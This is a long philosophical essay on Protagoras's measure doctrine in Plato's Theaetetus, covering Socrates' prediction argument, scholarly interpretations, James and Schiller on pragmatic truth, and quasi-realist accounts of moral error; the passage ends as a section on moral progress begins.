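| Existing ends | The new state better serves aims he already has | Depends on his aims | Depends on his aims |
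| Independent good | The new state is better whatever anyone thinks | Depends on what is good | Depends on what is good |

The standard of earlier preference fits the measure doctrine most simply, because it leaves the decision to the patient when somebody proposes to change him. By this standard, Leon's diet made him worse off, however pleased he is with it now. The standard also implies that a teacher cannot improve a pupil in any way the pupil did not already want.

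Later preference seems closer to what Protagoras has in mind. Keeling takes a "better" appearance in the speech to be one that is preferred, and in his example of a vintner and a customer, it is enough that the customer himself regards the change as an improvement. By this standard Leon's diet was a success, but his physician would also succeed by taking him off it, and again by putting him back on.

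The same thing happens whenever people come to prefer whatever state they are in. Every change is then for the worse by their earlier preferences and for the better by their later ones. Protagoras can use neither standard, because when he says that the healthy condition is better than the sick one, he presumably also means that falling ill again would be a change for the worse. He can't choose the later preference on the ground that Leon sees more clearly after the diet, because that would make Leon's later opinion truer than his earlier one. He could count a change as an improvement only if the patient prefers the new state both before and after it. That works for the sick man and his dinner, but it doesn't settle which of Leon's two states is better.

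Protagoras makes this harder for himself earlier in the speech. To escape a puzzle about memory, he asks whether anyone would admit that a person who has become unlike his earlier self is still the same person, and he suggests that we might have to speak of infinitely many people instead of one. If the Leon who loves salt and the Leon who follows the diet are two different men, the physician has replaced one contented man with another and has not made anybody better.

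The standard of healthy functioning favours one judgement over the other, because Leon's blood pressure falls on the diet and rises again when he gives it up. This standard suits the physician and also the farmer, whose plants have no preferences. (Aristotle later said that healthy people perceive truly, which Protagoras cannot say.) It is harder to apply to judgements of taste. A palate that can detect a single grain of salt may work better than one that can't, but it doesn't follow that the soup its owner prefers is better.

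By a standard of existing ends, whether the diet was an improvement would depend on what Leon already wants, not on his opinion of the diet. He may want to see his grandchildren grow up, and he may also want to go on eating salted fish with his friends on Fridays. If he cares more about the grandchildren, the diet was an improvement, even though he didn't think so when he started it. Leon is the authority on what his aims are, but he can be wrong about what will achieve them. For example, he may be quite sure that salt does him no harm when it does.

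Someone who believes in an independent good would say that the diet improved Leon if a longer life really is worth more than the pleasure of salt, whatever Leon or his physician thinks. This standard gives a definite answer only when combined with a view about what is good, and believers in the measure doctrine have more reason to reject it than any other standard.

### The dilemma about "better"

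The physician thinks Leon would be better off in state B, but before the diet Leon thinks he is better off in state A. Protagoras has to say whether the measure doctrine covers these two opinions.

If it does, "B is better" is true for the physician and false for Leon, and Leon, who is content with his state, has nothing for her to cure. Protagoras defined the wise man as someone who makes good things appear where bad things appeared and were, but nothing about Leon's dinners appears bad to him, so nothing about them is bad for him. The physician may still want to change his tastes, but Leon may want her to like salted fish, and Protagoras has given no reason why her wish should count for more than his. The same is true of a city that is happy with a ruinous law and a pupil who sees nothing wrong with his own ignorance.

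If the doctrine does not cover these opinions, "B is better for Leon" can be true while Leon denies it. He then has a false belief about what is good for him, although Protagoras has said that no one thinks falsely. At least one evaluative judgement is then true regardless of who is judging. The physician who recognises this truth knows something that Leon doesn't, so her wisdom consists partly in knowledge after all.

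Socrates later steers Protagoras towards this second position by suggesting that not everyone knows what is wholesome for himself. Keeling notes that nobody had a false belief in the defence, but a few pages later some cities' beliefs about what will benefit them are superior to others' "with respect to truth".

A relativist about taste could accept this concession, though it would defeat relativism about every opinion, or about every evaluative opinion. She can say that whether salt is good for Leon's heart is an ordinary factual question and whether the soup is tasty is not. But the relativist then has to explain the authority of experts on soup some other way. The physician's opinion of Leon's diet carries weight because she knows more than he does about hearts, and that knowledge gives her no special standing on whether the soup tastes good.

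### Relative and objective benefit in Plato's examples

Scholars disagree about which kind of benefit Protagoras is talking about. In "The Apology of Protagoras", A. T. Cole finds both kinds in the speech. According to Cole, the physician only has to replace what the patient finds disagreeable with appearances that the patient thinks good, but the orator has to do the city real good, whatever its citizens think is good for it. Cole believes that the physician's sort of expertise was Protagoras's own idea and fits the measure doctrine, and that the orator's sort was not his idea and does not fit the doctrine. He concludes that when Plato later makes Protagoras admit that some people don't know what benefits them, Plato misinterprets him by treating the physician as another orator.

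Burnyeat agrees with Cole about the physician and the orator, and adds that the example of the plants could be read either way. The text leaves a little room for another reading, because in Fowler's translation the orator replaces what is evil "to them", which might mean evil in the citizens' own opinion. A city could think a blood feud both right and catastrophic, and an orator who persuaded it that making peace was right would then benefit it by its own standards. But few cities that need good advice realise that what they think right is harming them, and for the rest Cole's reading of the orator is the natural one.

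Duque finds less objectivity in Protagoras than Cole does in the orator. He argues that Protagoras, in both the *Theaetetus* and the *Protagoras*, denies that the good is one thing and that there is any objective standard by which advantageous things could actually benefit us in the future.

Many scholars have concluded that the defence is not Protagoras's own, because its view of wisdom seems to conflict with the measure doctrine. Keeling lists Cole, McDowell, Burnyeat and Zina Giannopoulou among them, though Giannopoulou allows that Protagoras would have found this conception of wisdom acceptable. W. K. C. Guthrie, by contrast, thought that Protagoras did not write the defence but that it is probably faithful to what he taught. Keeling stays neutral. He points out that Protagoras may not have noticed or cared about the inconsistency, and that nothing in the defence's view of wisdom would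 be out of place in Plato's *Protagoras*.

Keeling's caution seems right, since an inconsistency is poor evidence that a philosopher didn't hold a view. Socrates provides better evidence just after the speech. He reminds Theodorus that Protagoras "granted" that some people surpass others on questions of better and worse, but then worries that he and Theodorus had no authority to make this concession for him. So he returns to the measure doctrine, which Protagoras did state, and bases the self-refutation argument on that alone. Plato evidently expected some readers to doubt that the real Protagoras would have made the concession.

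### Replies open to Protagoras

Protagoras could refuse to apply the word "true" to comparisons. McCoy considers the objection that if one perception is better than another, it must be *truly* better, and the wise man must know that it is. She answers that Protagoras uses "true" only of what an individual perceives, and uses words like "good" and "beneficial" to compare perceptions. The objection assumes that truth applies beyond individual perceptions, which Protagoras disputes. "Better" then means better for some purpose, such as persuading a patient to take medicine that will make her healthier. The patient cares whether the treatment works, not whether her physician explains it by germs or by the four humours.

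McCoy concludes that the position is consistent, however far it departs from ordinary ways of speaking. She finds support in a joke that Socrates makes after the self-refutation argument. He says that if Protagoras put his head up out of the ground, he would probably show that Socrates had been talking nonsense. The joke is weak evidence that Plato thought Protagoras had a good answer, because Protagoras then ducks back down and runs away.

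Her reply removes the contradiction, but if comparisons are neither true nor false, the measure doctrine covers much less than Protagoras claimed. He said that whatever a person thinks is true for him, and a person can think "I was better off before the diet." Results also don't always settle the argument. Leon and his physician could agree about his blood pressure and about everything he has eaten since spring, and still disagree about whether the diet has made his life better.

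Protagoras could say instead that "better" is always relative to a person's circumstances, not to his opinions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy favours a similar interpretation, which it calls pluralist. In Plato's *Protagoras*, the sophist insists that the same thing can be good for a man when applied in one way and harmful when applied in another. The encyclopedia takes him to mean that what is useful varies more because reality is manifold than because people have different beliefs about what is good. For example, an ointment may heal the skin but poison anyone who swallows it, whatever they believe about it.

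This seems to be his best reply on health and politics. A diet can be good for Leon and bad for a labourer who sweats all day. So Leon does have something to cure, even though he is content, and Protagoras need not believe that the same things are good for everyone. But Leon is no longer the measure of what is good for him. If he believes that salt is good for him, he is wrong, so Protagoras has to give up the idea that nobody thinks falsely.

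Protagoras could also apply his theory to the physician's opinion that B is better than A, and say that it is no truer than Leon's opinion, only better. Leon can then ask what makes it better. If Protagoras replies that his claim that it is better is also only better and not truer, Leon can ask what makes that claim better. Protagoras can keep answering this way without contradicting himself, but his answers give Leon no reason to start the diet unless Leon already accepts the standard Protagoras uses to rank opinions.

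Finally, Protagoras could accept that a contented man has nothing to cure, and offer his services only to people who want them. His prices suited this policy, since according to Plato's *Protagoras* his pupils could pay either his normal fee or whatever they thought the lessons were worth. Keeling reports that Matthew Evans uses this arrangement to defend Protagoras, who can say that somebody would be better off with a different belief without claiming that anything is absolutely true. The pupil decides whether to come and, afterwards, how much the lessons helped him.

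On this view experts have real but modest authority. A physician may treat people who ask for treatment, but she has no authority to overrule Leon. The policy gives no guidance about a delirious man who refuses water, or about a city that must adopt one law for citizens who want different things. Even the case of a willing pupil is slightly odd, because he sets the price after the lessons have changed how he thinks. Keeling accepts that each person might decide for himself what counts as an improvement. He argues that this still does not rescue Protagoras, because to improve people even by their own standards, an expert must sometimes foresee their perceptions better than they can.

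## Experts' predictions of what other people will perceive

A physician choosing a drug and a cook planning a dinner both have to predict how things will seem to someone else. Socrates bases his last objection to Protagoras on this fact, after asking whether Protagoras could defend a weaker claim than that every opinion is true for whoever holds it.

### Restricted relativism

After the self-refutation argument, Socrates asks Theodorus where the measure doctrine would stand most firmly. He suggests, in Fowler's translation in *Plato in Twelve Volumes* (Plato 1921), that hot, dry, sweet and everything of that sort are, for each person, as they appear to that person. But not every woman, child or beast knows what is wholesome for it and can cure itself. Under this restricted relativism, each person is the measure only of perceptual qualities. Cities are still the measure of what is just for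 them, but not of what will be advantageous.

Keeling explains the retreat by the scope of the self-refutation argument, which concerned beliefs about the measure doctrine itself. Those beliefs are far removed from perception, and the argument gave no reason to think that a man can be wrong about whether his soup is hot. The discussion had also started with perceptual qualities, in the example of the cold wind.

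The retreat settles whether the citizen or the city is the measure when the two disagree. Keeling points out that once individuals are the measure only of perceptual qualities, a religious dissident's opinion about piety no longer competes with her community's. She may feel that she has lost the argument by definition.

The retreat also creates a problem, because what is just may no longer be beneficial, and a law can be perfectly just for a city that it is ruining. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Socrates obviously dislikes this result but does not directly explain why. Instead he digresses into a long comparison between philosophers and men who have spent their lives in the law courts. When he returns to the argument, he takes up the concession about what is advantageous.

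Restricted relativism is still a strong doctrine, since it covers beliefs about perceptual qualities as well as perceptions. On this view, a man who believes that his wine is sweet is right, for himself. He may also believe that tomorrow's wine will be sweet to him, and Socrates asks whether he must be right about that too.

### Fever, wine, music, dinner and speeches

In Plato, Protagoras holds that each person has within himself the standard for judging what is white, heavy or light. Socrates observes that cities pass laws for their future advantage but often fail to secure it. He then asks, about the future in general, whether each person also has within himself the standard for judging what will happen, so that whatever he thinks will happen to him does happen.

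Suppose an ordinary man thinks he will catch a fever and feel hot, and a physician thinks he won't. Socrates asks which of them will turn out to be right. He then offers Protagoras' usual reply, that they may both be right because the man will become hot and feverish for himself but not for the physician. Theodorus calls this ridiculous without giving a reason, and Socrates does not offer the reply again.

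The grape grower's opinion about whether a wine will turn out sweet or dry counts for more than that of a lyre-player, who is an expert on something else. Keeling takes this as a sign of how narrow such authority is, since a cook's opinions about politics, for example, are no more likely to be correct than anyone else's.

The musical example does Protagoras the most damage. Before anyone has played a piece, a musician can judge better than a gymnastic trainer what will seem in tune, even to the trainer himself. If Socrates had said only that the musician knows what will be in tune, Protagoras could have answered that it would be in tune for the musician. But the musician is predicting how the piece will sound to the trainer, and the trainer will decide whether the prediction came true, so the argument doesn't need to assume that trained listeners hear more truly than untrained ones.

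Similarly, while dinner is being prepared, the cook can judge better than a guest who cannot cook how much the guest will enjoy it. Socrates deliberately sets aside the pleasures the guest is having now or has had before.

Socrates' last example is Protagoras himself. He asks whether Protagoras could predict better than an untrained person which arguments each of us will find persuasive in court. Theodorus, who knew Protagoras, replies that he emphatically claimed to surpass everyone at this. Socrates says that nobody would have paid his fees otherwise. The Greek of this remark is uncertain. In Fowler's version, Protagoras had to convince his pupils that no prophet could judge the future better than he could. In Christopher Rowe's, which Keeling follows, he would have had no pupils if he had told them that no seer could judge it better than the pupils themselves. In both versions, Protagoras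 needs to be the better forecaster. This case isn't about perception, so Socrates' argument applies to more than restricted relativism.

Socrates concludes that Protagoras must agree that some people are wiser than others and that the wiser person is a measure. Socrates, who claims to know nothing, does not have to be a measure.

### The prediction argument

Theodorus thinks that this argument catches Protagoras out most clearly, and Aristotle later cited it with approval. Wakijo (2008), in *Future Judgment and Protagoras' Measure Doctrine*, treats it as the last of three attempts to refute the measure doctrine in the first part of the dialogue. It has had much less attention than the self-refutation argument, although David Sedley calls it the "decisive knockout blow". Keeling, who quotes him, gives it a full reconstruction. In steps, it runs roughly as follows:

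1. An expert, in Protagoras's sense, is someone who can improve how things appear to other people.
2. To do this, she has to foresee with some accuracy how things will appear to them.
3. Sometimes the other person has made his own prediction about what he will perceive, and it conflicts with hers.
4. If she is an expert, her predictions are more likely than his to be correct. So in some of these cases he has a false belief about what he himself will perceive.
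5. According to restricted relativism, every belief a person has about how things will appear to his own senses is true for him.
6. So if there are experts, restricted relativism is false.

The argument is directed at a pair of beliefs that Protagoras holds, and it leaves him free to give up either one.

Socrates describes the musician and Protagoras as people who judge better. Goldin, in *Humanism, Baboonism, and Future Being in Plato's Theaetetus*, suspects Socrates of distorting Protagoras's position. Protagoras had granted that some people have better beliefs, meaning ones they would rather have, but not that some people are better at believing. Goldin admits that the distortion may not be serious, because an expert who replaces unpleasant appearances with pleasant ones must act on beliefs about how to do it. If a physician promises that a drug will take away her patient's chills and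 it doesn't, she was wrong. Keeling makes the same point by separating two meanings of "better". An expert needs beliefs that are more likely to turn out true in order to produce appearances that people prefer.

Line 2 is perhaps the easiest to doubt. An optician tries one lens after another on a customer, asks each time whether the letters are clearer, and stops when the customer is satisfied. She has improved how things look to him without predicting which lens would do it, but she did predict that the procedure would end with a lens he liked. A customer who was sure that no lens could help him would have been wrong about what he was going to see.

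### The vintner and her customer

Theodorus had no reason for calling the double answer about the fever ridiculous, and Keeling supplies one. In his example, a customer who knows nothing about wine predicts that a certain wine will taste dry to him tomorrow, while an expert vintner predicts that it will taste sweet to the customer. Suppose the customer would prefer it sweet.

Adding "for him" and "for her" worked for the wind because there were two perceivers, one cold and one warm. Here both predictions are about the same perceiver. If the wine tastes sweet to the customer tomorrow then it does not taste dry to him, so on the relational properties reading the predictions simply conflict. To keep them apart, Protagoras has to use his qualifier a second time and apply it to the truth of each prediction. Writing T(p, x) for "p is true relative to x", he can say:

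- T(the wine will taste dry to the customer, the customer)
- T(the wine will taste sweet to the customer, the vintner)

These are compatible, but the vintner has done nothing for her customer. What she needed to bring about was this:

- T(the wine will taste sweet to the customer, the customer)

That conflicts with the first line, which implies that the customer will be drinking dry wine tomorrow by his own measure and that the vintner's success will be true only for her. No patient would pay a physician for a recovery that was true only for the physician.

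Keeling considers two ways in which the vintner might make her prediction come true for the customer as well. First, her belief might itself make the wine taste sweet to him. But it is hard to see why her belief should have this power when his has none, or what would happen if another vintner agreed with him. Second, she might persuade him to expect a sweet wine, and he might then taste one because he expects it. Protagoras's claim that teachers work on their pupils with words makes this more plausible. In both cases, though, the customer's original prediction was false, and restricted relativism covers all his predictions about his own perceptions, including those he has since abandoned. So Protagoras can protect the customer from error only by denying that the vintner has any expertise.

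Socrates could have raised a problem for restricted relativism without mentioning experts. If a man is sure he will hate oysters, but then tries one and likes it, his later judgement contradicts his own prediction. Socrates mentions experts because he also wants to show that someone else may be better able to predict what a person will perceive.

### Denying that the customer lasts until tomorrow

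Protagoras could reply that the man who predicts today that a wine will be dry and the man who finds it sweet tomorrow are different people. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests a reply of this kind, in which perhaps the future is now only what a person now believes it will be. Then no prediction is proved wrong, because it seems to one self that the wine will be dry and to a later self that it is sweet.

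Goldin develops the most sympathetic version of this reply. Socrates assumes that the same person asks for advice, takes it and finds out whether it worked, but Protagoras can reject this if he thinks that everything, including the perceiver, is always changing. Goldin acknowledges that a customer could then ask what he gains from advice if someone else will enjoy the results, and that a sophist whose lessons fail could say he is not the man who promised they would work. The comic poet Epicharmus wrote a scene in which a man refuses to pay his share of a party because he has grown since then and is no longer the person who owed the money. The other man hits him and uses the same argument to deny responsibility.

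Keeling objects that this reply also eliminates the vintner's expertise. To be useful, she must predict how the man in front of her will find the wine, but on this view he will no longer exist by then. If she can somehow predict what his successor will taste, her predictions can again conflict with the man's, and he can be wrong.

Goldin's Protagoras accepts that expertise has nothing to do with the future. He only changes how things seem at the moment from unpleasant to pleasant, which includes removing worry about the future. Goldin compares this with Plato's *Gorgias*, where Socrates dismisses rhetoric as a kind of flattery that aims at the pleasure of the moment. Protagoras might ask what is wrong with that if the moment is all there is. Goldin also likens this view to forms of Buddhist meditation that aim to recognise that there are thoughts but no thinker.

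This could be good advice for someone who lies awake worrying, but it doesn't describe a physician, who gives a drug because of what she expects it to do, whether that takes a minute or an hour.

Goldin adds that Protagoras doesn't have to deny that selves last. Protagoras can say that if some part of your life seems to you to require a lasting self, then there is one, for you. That concession makes the reply useless for most people who consult experts. A customer who buys wine for tomorrow's dinner thinks he will be there to drink it, so for him that is true. When the wine turns out sweet, he will think he was wrong the day before, and by the measure doctrine that is also true for him. Protagoras can still say that the prediction was true for the customer when he made it, but the customer now has a reason, by his own measure, to ask the vintner next time.

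Goldin ends in doubt. He asks whether he could believe that the Messiah will arrive in his lifetime and also hold that this belief is true only for him and only now, so that nothing in the rest of his life could show it to be false. If nobody can hold both beliefs, Socrates' argument succeeds. Holding both seems very hard, because someone who expects an event usually accepts that it might not happen.

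### Customers who decide what is better, or have no opinion

As Keeling argues, it doesn't help Protagoras here to let each customer decide what counts as an improvement. Even if the customer is the only judge of whether a sweet taste is better than a dry one, his prediction of a dry taste was still wrong.

A more effective reply is that lay people often make no prediction. Keeling concedes that a customer who recognises his ignorance may have no idea how the wine will taste. The vintner tells him that it will be sweet, he believes her, and it tastes sweet to him, so nobody has had a false belief. If every lay person were like this customer, restricted relativism could be compatible with expertise.

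But customers do disagree with vintners, and a single customer who is wrong about how a wine will taste to him refutes the doctrine. The modest customer doesn't help Protagoras much either. He probably has no opinion because he thinks the vintner is a better judge of what he will taste, which is what Socrates wants Protagoras to admit.

Protagoras could also give up the claim that some people are experts. Keeling allows that a relativist with no reputation to protect could say that wisdom, like knowledge, is equally distributed. He could then explain away every surprise by saying that the self has changed, since he would no longer need anyone to predict anything. Protagoras himself would find this hard to accept, partly because he charged fees for his teaching. He also evidently thought that he knew things his pupils didn't. In Plato's *Protagoras* he says that the most important part of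 a man's education is skill in poetry, which includes recognising what the poets have composed correctly and being able to explain it when asked.

### What will seem good and what is good

Socrates immediately admits that he has not refuted everyone's present perceptions. He tells Theodorus that it is harder, and perhaps impossible, to show that people are wrong about what they are feeling at the moment or about opinions that arise directly from it. Cooper agrees that if any part of the measure doctrine survives, it will be the part about immediate sense perception. Plato later denies that perception is knowledge, but his final argument for this is that the mind uses concepts such as existence and sameness, which it does not get through the senses.

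The prediction argument relies on the lay person's authority about what he perceives now. The musician was right about what would seem in tune to the trainer only if it does seem in tune to the trainer. If the wine tastes dry to the customer when he drinks it, the vintner who predicted otherwise was wrong, whatever her training.

A relativist about taste can therefore accept the argument, provided she claims only that people's *present* judgements of taste are true for them. It also gives her a partial answer to why anyone pays for an expert's opinion, which is that they want a forecast of their own reactions. A waiter who has watched hundreds of people eat the fish can give a new diner a useful forecast, even if he lacks good taste or doesn't like fish himself.

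Forecasts of this kind leave a good deal open, as Socrates' own examples show.

| Example | What the expert can foresee | What the forecast leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fever | Whether the patient will feel hot | Whether he should accept treatment |
| Wine | Whether it will taste sweet to the drinker | Whether it is a good wine |
| Music | What will seem in tune to the trainer | Whether the piece is worth hearing |
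| Dinner | How much the guest will enjoy it | Whether it is good for him |
| Speeches | Which arguments will persuade the jurors | Whether their verdict will be just |

Socrates comes to these cases from a discussion of laws, which cities want to *be* advantageous and not merely to seem so. To show that some lawmaker knows what is advantageous, he relies on Theodorus's agreement that cities often miss their aim and that one adviser can be better than another, rather than on the five cases.

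A dinner that seems pleasant to a guest is pleasant for him, so the difference between seeming and being hardly matters for pleasure. It matters a great deal in court, where Protagoras may know exactly which speech will make an acquittal seem just to the jury and can use that knowledge on behalf of a guilty man. Plato appears to have noticed how limited this sort of expertise is. Keeling points out that Socrates speaks throughout the argument of the experts' opinions and never of their knowledge. In the digression about philosophers and law courts, Socrates reserves the word "wisdom" for knowing that the best life is to become as righteous as possible, and calls other kinds of cleverness paltry.

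The same gap appears in Leon's case. Suppose he is sure that food with less salt will never taste good to him, but his physician predicts that it will in two months. If he tries the diet and she is right, she knew his future palate better than he did. But she could have predicted just as confidently that he would learn to love salt again if he gave up the diet, so he cannot learn from her predictions which tastes he should have.

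## Accounts of improvement that do not start from truth

Leon can't use predictions to work out which of his two ways of tasting is better. People usually explain why one judgement is better than another by saying that it is more likely to be true. Some philosophers instead start with what makes a new belief or attitude an improvement on an old one, and use that to explain truth. Pragmatists have applied this idea to beliefs of every kind, and expressivists apply it mainly to evaluative judgements.

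### James on what makes a belief true

In *Pragmatism's Conception of Truth*, William James (1907) accepts the nearly universal view that a true idea agrees with reality, but asks what this agreement consists in. A person who shuts his eyes and thinks of a clock may have a mental copy of its dial. But unless he is a clockmaker, he has nothing like a copy of the works, and it is hard to see what a copy of a spring's elasticity would be. James proposes that an idea agrees with reality when it successfully guides people in dealing with reality.

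James imagines being lost and starving in the woods and finding what looks like a cow-path. He thinks there must be a house at the end of it, follows it and is saved. The idea brought him to the experiences it had led him to expect, which is what James means by verifying an idea. In his view, it makes no difference whether we call such an idea useful because it is true or true because it is useful.

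People never test most of their beliefs like this. James compares these beliefs to banknotes, which pass as long as nobody refuses them, although somebody must be able to redeem them for cash. So an idea can be true before anyone has checked it, provided people could verify it.

James sums up the true as "only the expedient in the way of our thinking", meaning expedient in the long run and on the whole. Ptolemy's astronomy was expedient for centuries, but later experience didn't fit it, so people now call it false, or true only within certain limits. For James, the absolutely true is what no further experience will ever alter, an ideal on which people imagine their present truths will one day converge.

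On this account, Socrates is right that the vintner's prediction was true and her customer's was false, because only hers led to what he then tasted.

### False beliefs that do people good

Bertrand Russell and G. E. Moore, two of James's early critics, objected that a belief can be useful and still be false. Suppose that Nadia has had a stroke and believes that almost everyone in her condition learns to walk again, when only about half do. Her false belief gets her through her exercises every morning, and by summer she is walking.

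James knew a cruder version of this complaint, that pragmatists call anything true if they find it pleasant to say, and he called it an impudent slander. He thought nobody feels the pressure of objective control more than a pragmatist, because a new belief has to fit both the truths people already have and whatever their senses force on them. Nadia's belief doesn't fit the hospital's records. If she relied on it to advise other patients, it would fail about half the time. In the preface to *The Meaning of Truth*, James also describes truth as a relation between an idea and its object. The object of Nadia's belief is what happens to patients like her, and her own recovery is only one case.

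This reply deals with the example, but it changes what "expedient" means. Nadia may never see the records or advise anyone, in which case her belief will serve her well for the rest of her life. To call it false, James has to ignore most of the good it did her and ask only whether it fits the evidence, which is close to what his opponents meant by truth. He admits that consistency with earlier truths and new facts is always the most important satisfaction a scientific theory can offer, and that we choose by taste only when two theories fit equally well.

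Evidence doesn't constrain evaluative judgements so tightly. Leon's opinion that heavily salted food tastes best fitted everything he tasted before the diet, and the opposite opinion fits everything he has tasted since. To find out which opinion is more expedient in the long run, he would have to know how much a longer life is worth compared with salted fish. He can't use James's formula to work that out, because he would need the answer to apply it.

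### Schiller's defence of Protagoras

*Flowers in the Desert* describes F. C. S. Schiller as a British outlier in pragmatism, a movement that some considered distinctly American. Schiller called his version Humanism and traced it back to Protagoras. He defended Protagoras in an essay in *Studies in Humanism* (1907), and a year later he examined the speech in the *Theaetetus* again in the pamphlet *Plato or Protagoras?*.

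Schiller thinks that "man" in Protagoras's sentence means both each individual and humanity in general. Anyone who has to deal with a person must take account of how things appear to him, even if the appearance is a whim or a hallucination. But people also share many truths, and Schiller doubts that Protagoras could have overlooked this. He wants to know how people get from the private truths to the shared ones, and he finds the beginnings of an answer in the speech:

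1. Every judgement is real for the person who makes it, but some judgements are more valuable than others.
2. People keep the judgements that serve them best and abandon the rest.
3. The surviving judgements accumulate into a body of opinion that practically everyone shares.
4. This shared body of opinion is objective truth. Calling a judgement true is therefore a way of valuing it, as calling it good is.

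If this is right, Protagoras and the pragmatists differ mainly in vocabulary. Schiller prefers to reserve "true" for judgements that have proved their value, so he could say that a pupil's improved opinion is truer *because* it is better.

Schiller also admires a moral idea in the speech. A sick man lacks more than instruction, so telling him the facts will not cure him. Education, similarly, replaces an old self with a new one. Schiller contrasts this with the view, which he attributes to Plato, that wickedness is a kind of ignorance.

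His argument that the speech preserves what Protagoras really taught is weaker. He claims that Plato plainly did not understand the speech and so could not have invented it. His evidence is that Plato hides his failure to answer it behind brilliant digressions. Plato does digress, but Socrates then returns with the prediction argument, which challenges the kind of wisdom the speech describes.

Schiller's account of how judgements survive has a more serious problem. He compares their survival to natural selection, which is plausible for sense perception, because people who misjudge distances get hurt. But in moral and aesthetic matters, he observes, society establishes an "objective" order by "coercing or cajoling" people who disagree. A city that exiled everyone who disliked its music would soon agree about music, but nobody's ear would have improved. Schiller needs a way to distinguish this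 agreement from agreement reached through learning, and he can't do so by counting the people who agree. The question of who decides what counts as an improvement had practical importance for him, since he later connected Humanism increasingly often with his interest in eugenics.

### Expressivism and quasi-realism

Expressivists think that evaluative judgements express attitudes, such as approval or a decision about what to do. Suppose Ingrid thinks it wrong to break a promise made to a dying man, even if nobody would know, and Tomas thinks there is nothing wrong with it. According to expressivists, Ingrid is against breaking such promises and Tomas isn't. They disagree in the way a couple might about whether to move to the country. Charles Stevenson, an early expressivist, called this disagreement in attitude. It explains why their judgements conflict without requiring a moral fact that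 one of them has missed or a separate truth for each.

People call moral judgements true, and they sometimes wonder whether their own are mistaken. Simon Blackburn developed quasi-realism to show that an expressivist can do the same, whereas a plain expressivist might say that moral judgements are neither true nor false. Blackburn treats "It is true that slavery is wrong" as adding nothing to "Slavery is wrong", so anyone who condemns slavery can say both.

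Blackburn has a harder time explaining mistakes, since on his view there is no moral fact for a judgement to get wrong. *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken* (Ridge 2015) describes the usual quasi-realist account, on which someone who says "I believe this, but I might be mistaken" is worried that some change for the better would lead her to abandon the belief. In *Ruling Passions* (1998), Blackburn mentions information, sensitivity, maturity, imagination and coherence as qualities he admires and might lack. Ingrid can suspect that her view of promises comes from inexperience, such as never having looked after anyone who was dying.

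According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism*, the remaining difference between quasi-realists and realists is whether they use moral facts to explain events. A realist may say that people turned against slavery partly because it was wrong. A quasi-realist agrees that it was wrong, but explains the change by things like slave revolts and the stories that escaped slaves told, not by any moral fact.

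### The partial judge

The order of explanation is easier to see in an example. Pavel is on the jury of a piano competition, and one of his pupils, Ilse, is competing.

1. Pavel believes that juries should reward playing, and he despises jurors who favour their friends.
2. He judges that Ilse played best.
3. A colleague points out that he has ranked his own pupils first for six years running, so he listens to the recordings again without knowing who is playing.
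4. This time he prefers another pianist. He is glad that he listened again, because he admires judgements made this way and is ashamed of the other kind.
5. He therefore says that he was wrong about Ilse, and that it is not true that she played best.

A realist would explain why Pavel's change of verdict was an improvement (step 4) by the falsity of his first verdict (step 5). On this view, there was a fact about who played best, and listening without names is better because it is more likely to reveal that fact. A quasi-realist reverses the order of explanation. Pavel's attitudes lead him to count the change as an improvement, so he accepts his second verdict and rejects his first, and he is doing no more than this when he calls the first one false.

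Pavel has an advantage over Leon, who preferred whichever palate he had at the time. Pavel disapproved of favouritism before he changed his mind about Ilse, so he can call the change a gain by standards he held throughout. But he could also change in the other direction. After years of teaching, he might decide that a teacher owes loyalty to his pupils and come to regard his old impartiality as coldness. He would count this as an improvement too. A quasi-realist who dislikes the second change can say it made Pavel worse, but she is then speaking from her own attitudes, not his.

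### Egan's objection

In *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error*, Egan (2007) considers the suspicion that if views like Blackburn's are right, nobody can be wrong about morality. He finds this surprisingly hard to prove, because the idea that mistaken judgements would not survive improvement explains most of what people have in mind when they worry about moral error. However, he argues that this explanation fails in one kind of case.

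Call a judgement stable if the person who holds it would keep it through every change that he or she would count as an improvement. Someone whose stable judgement is mistaken has made a fundamental error, which more information or reflection of a kind they respect would never correct. Suppose Ingrid's judgement about promises and Tomas's opposite judgement are both stable. From Ingrid's point of view, the argument goes like this:

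1. For me to be mistaken is for some improving change to lead me to give up my judgement.
2. My judgement is stable, so no change that I would count as an improvement would lead me to give it up.
3. So my judgement is not mistaken. I can know in advance that this holds for any judgement of mine that is stable, whatever it is about.
4. Tomas's judgement is stable as well, but by his idea of improvement and not by mine. I think that breaking the promise is wrong, so I think he is mistaken.
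5. So other people can be fundamentally wrong about morality, but I can't be.

Tomas can reach the same conclusion about himself by the same steps. This is a problem for a quasi-realist because Blackburn set out to preserve ordinary moral thought, and ordinary people don't believe that they are uniquely protected from moral error. Many would say that a slave-owner with a clear conscience was fundamentally wrong, and that they could be equally wrong about something themselves.

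Blackburn replied in "Truth and A Priori Possibility" (2009) that a quasi-realist need not accept step 3. Step 1 is about changes that *are* improvements, but step 2 is about changes that Ingrid would *count* as improvements. She can admit that the two may differ, because she might be too set in her ways to recognise some improvements. It would be smug of her to assume that anything firmly settled in her outlook must be true, and quasi-realism does not require her to assume it.

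This reply fits what people say, but it is unclear what attitude Ingrid expresses when she says there may be improvements she would never recognise. If calling a change an improvement expresses approval of it, she seems to approve of changes she would never approve of. She could answer that her approval is general, just as a beginner at chess believes that there are better moves than any he could pick out. But the beginner can explain what makes those moves better, since they help to win the game and the rules define winning. An expressivist can't point to anything in morality that, like checkmate, is independent of people's attitudes.

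According to Ridge, Egan also suggests that Blackburn's explanation of error is the only one available to a quasi-realist, so that if it fails, quasi-realism does too. Ridge disagrees. Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons, expressivists of a similar kind, claim instead that a quasi-realist doesn't have to accommodate every such thought about one's own fallibility.

*Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism*, a later assessment, disagrees with both Blackburn and Ridge. It concludes that if expressivism is true, none of us can coherently believe that we might be fundamentally mistaken, so quasi-realism cannot preserve everything that ordinary people say. It also presents this result as an advantage, a transcendental argument against unhealthy moral scepticism. Such an argument tries to show that a doubt undermines what makes it possible to think about the subject at all. On this view, Ingrid can still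 doubt any particular judgement, but not her whole moral outlook at once.

This conclusion is less smug than the one Egan describes, because being unable to make sense of a doubt is not a guarantee of being right. But it relieves a slave-owner with a clear conscience of doubt just as it does everyone else.

### Moral progress without moral facts

Most people regard the abolition of slavery as progress, not just change. Moral realists can say that people's beliefs came closer to the moral facts. Philosophers who reject moral realism need another account, and two of them have proposed one that starts from progress rather than truth.

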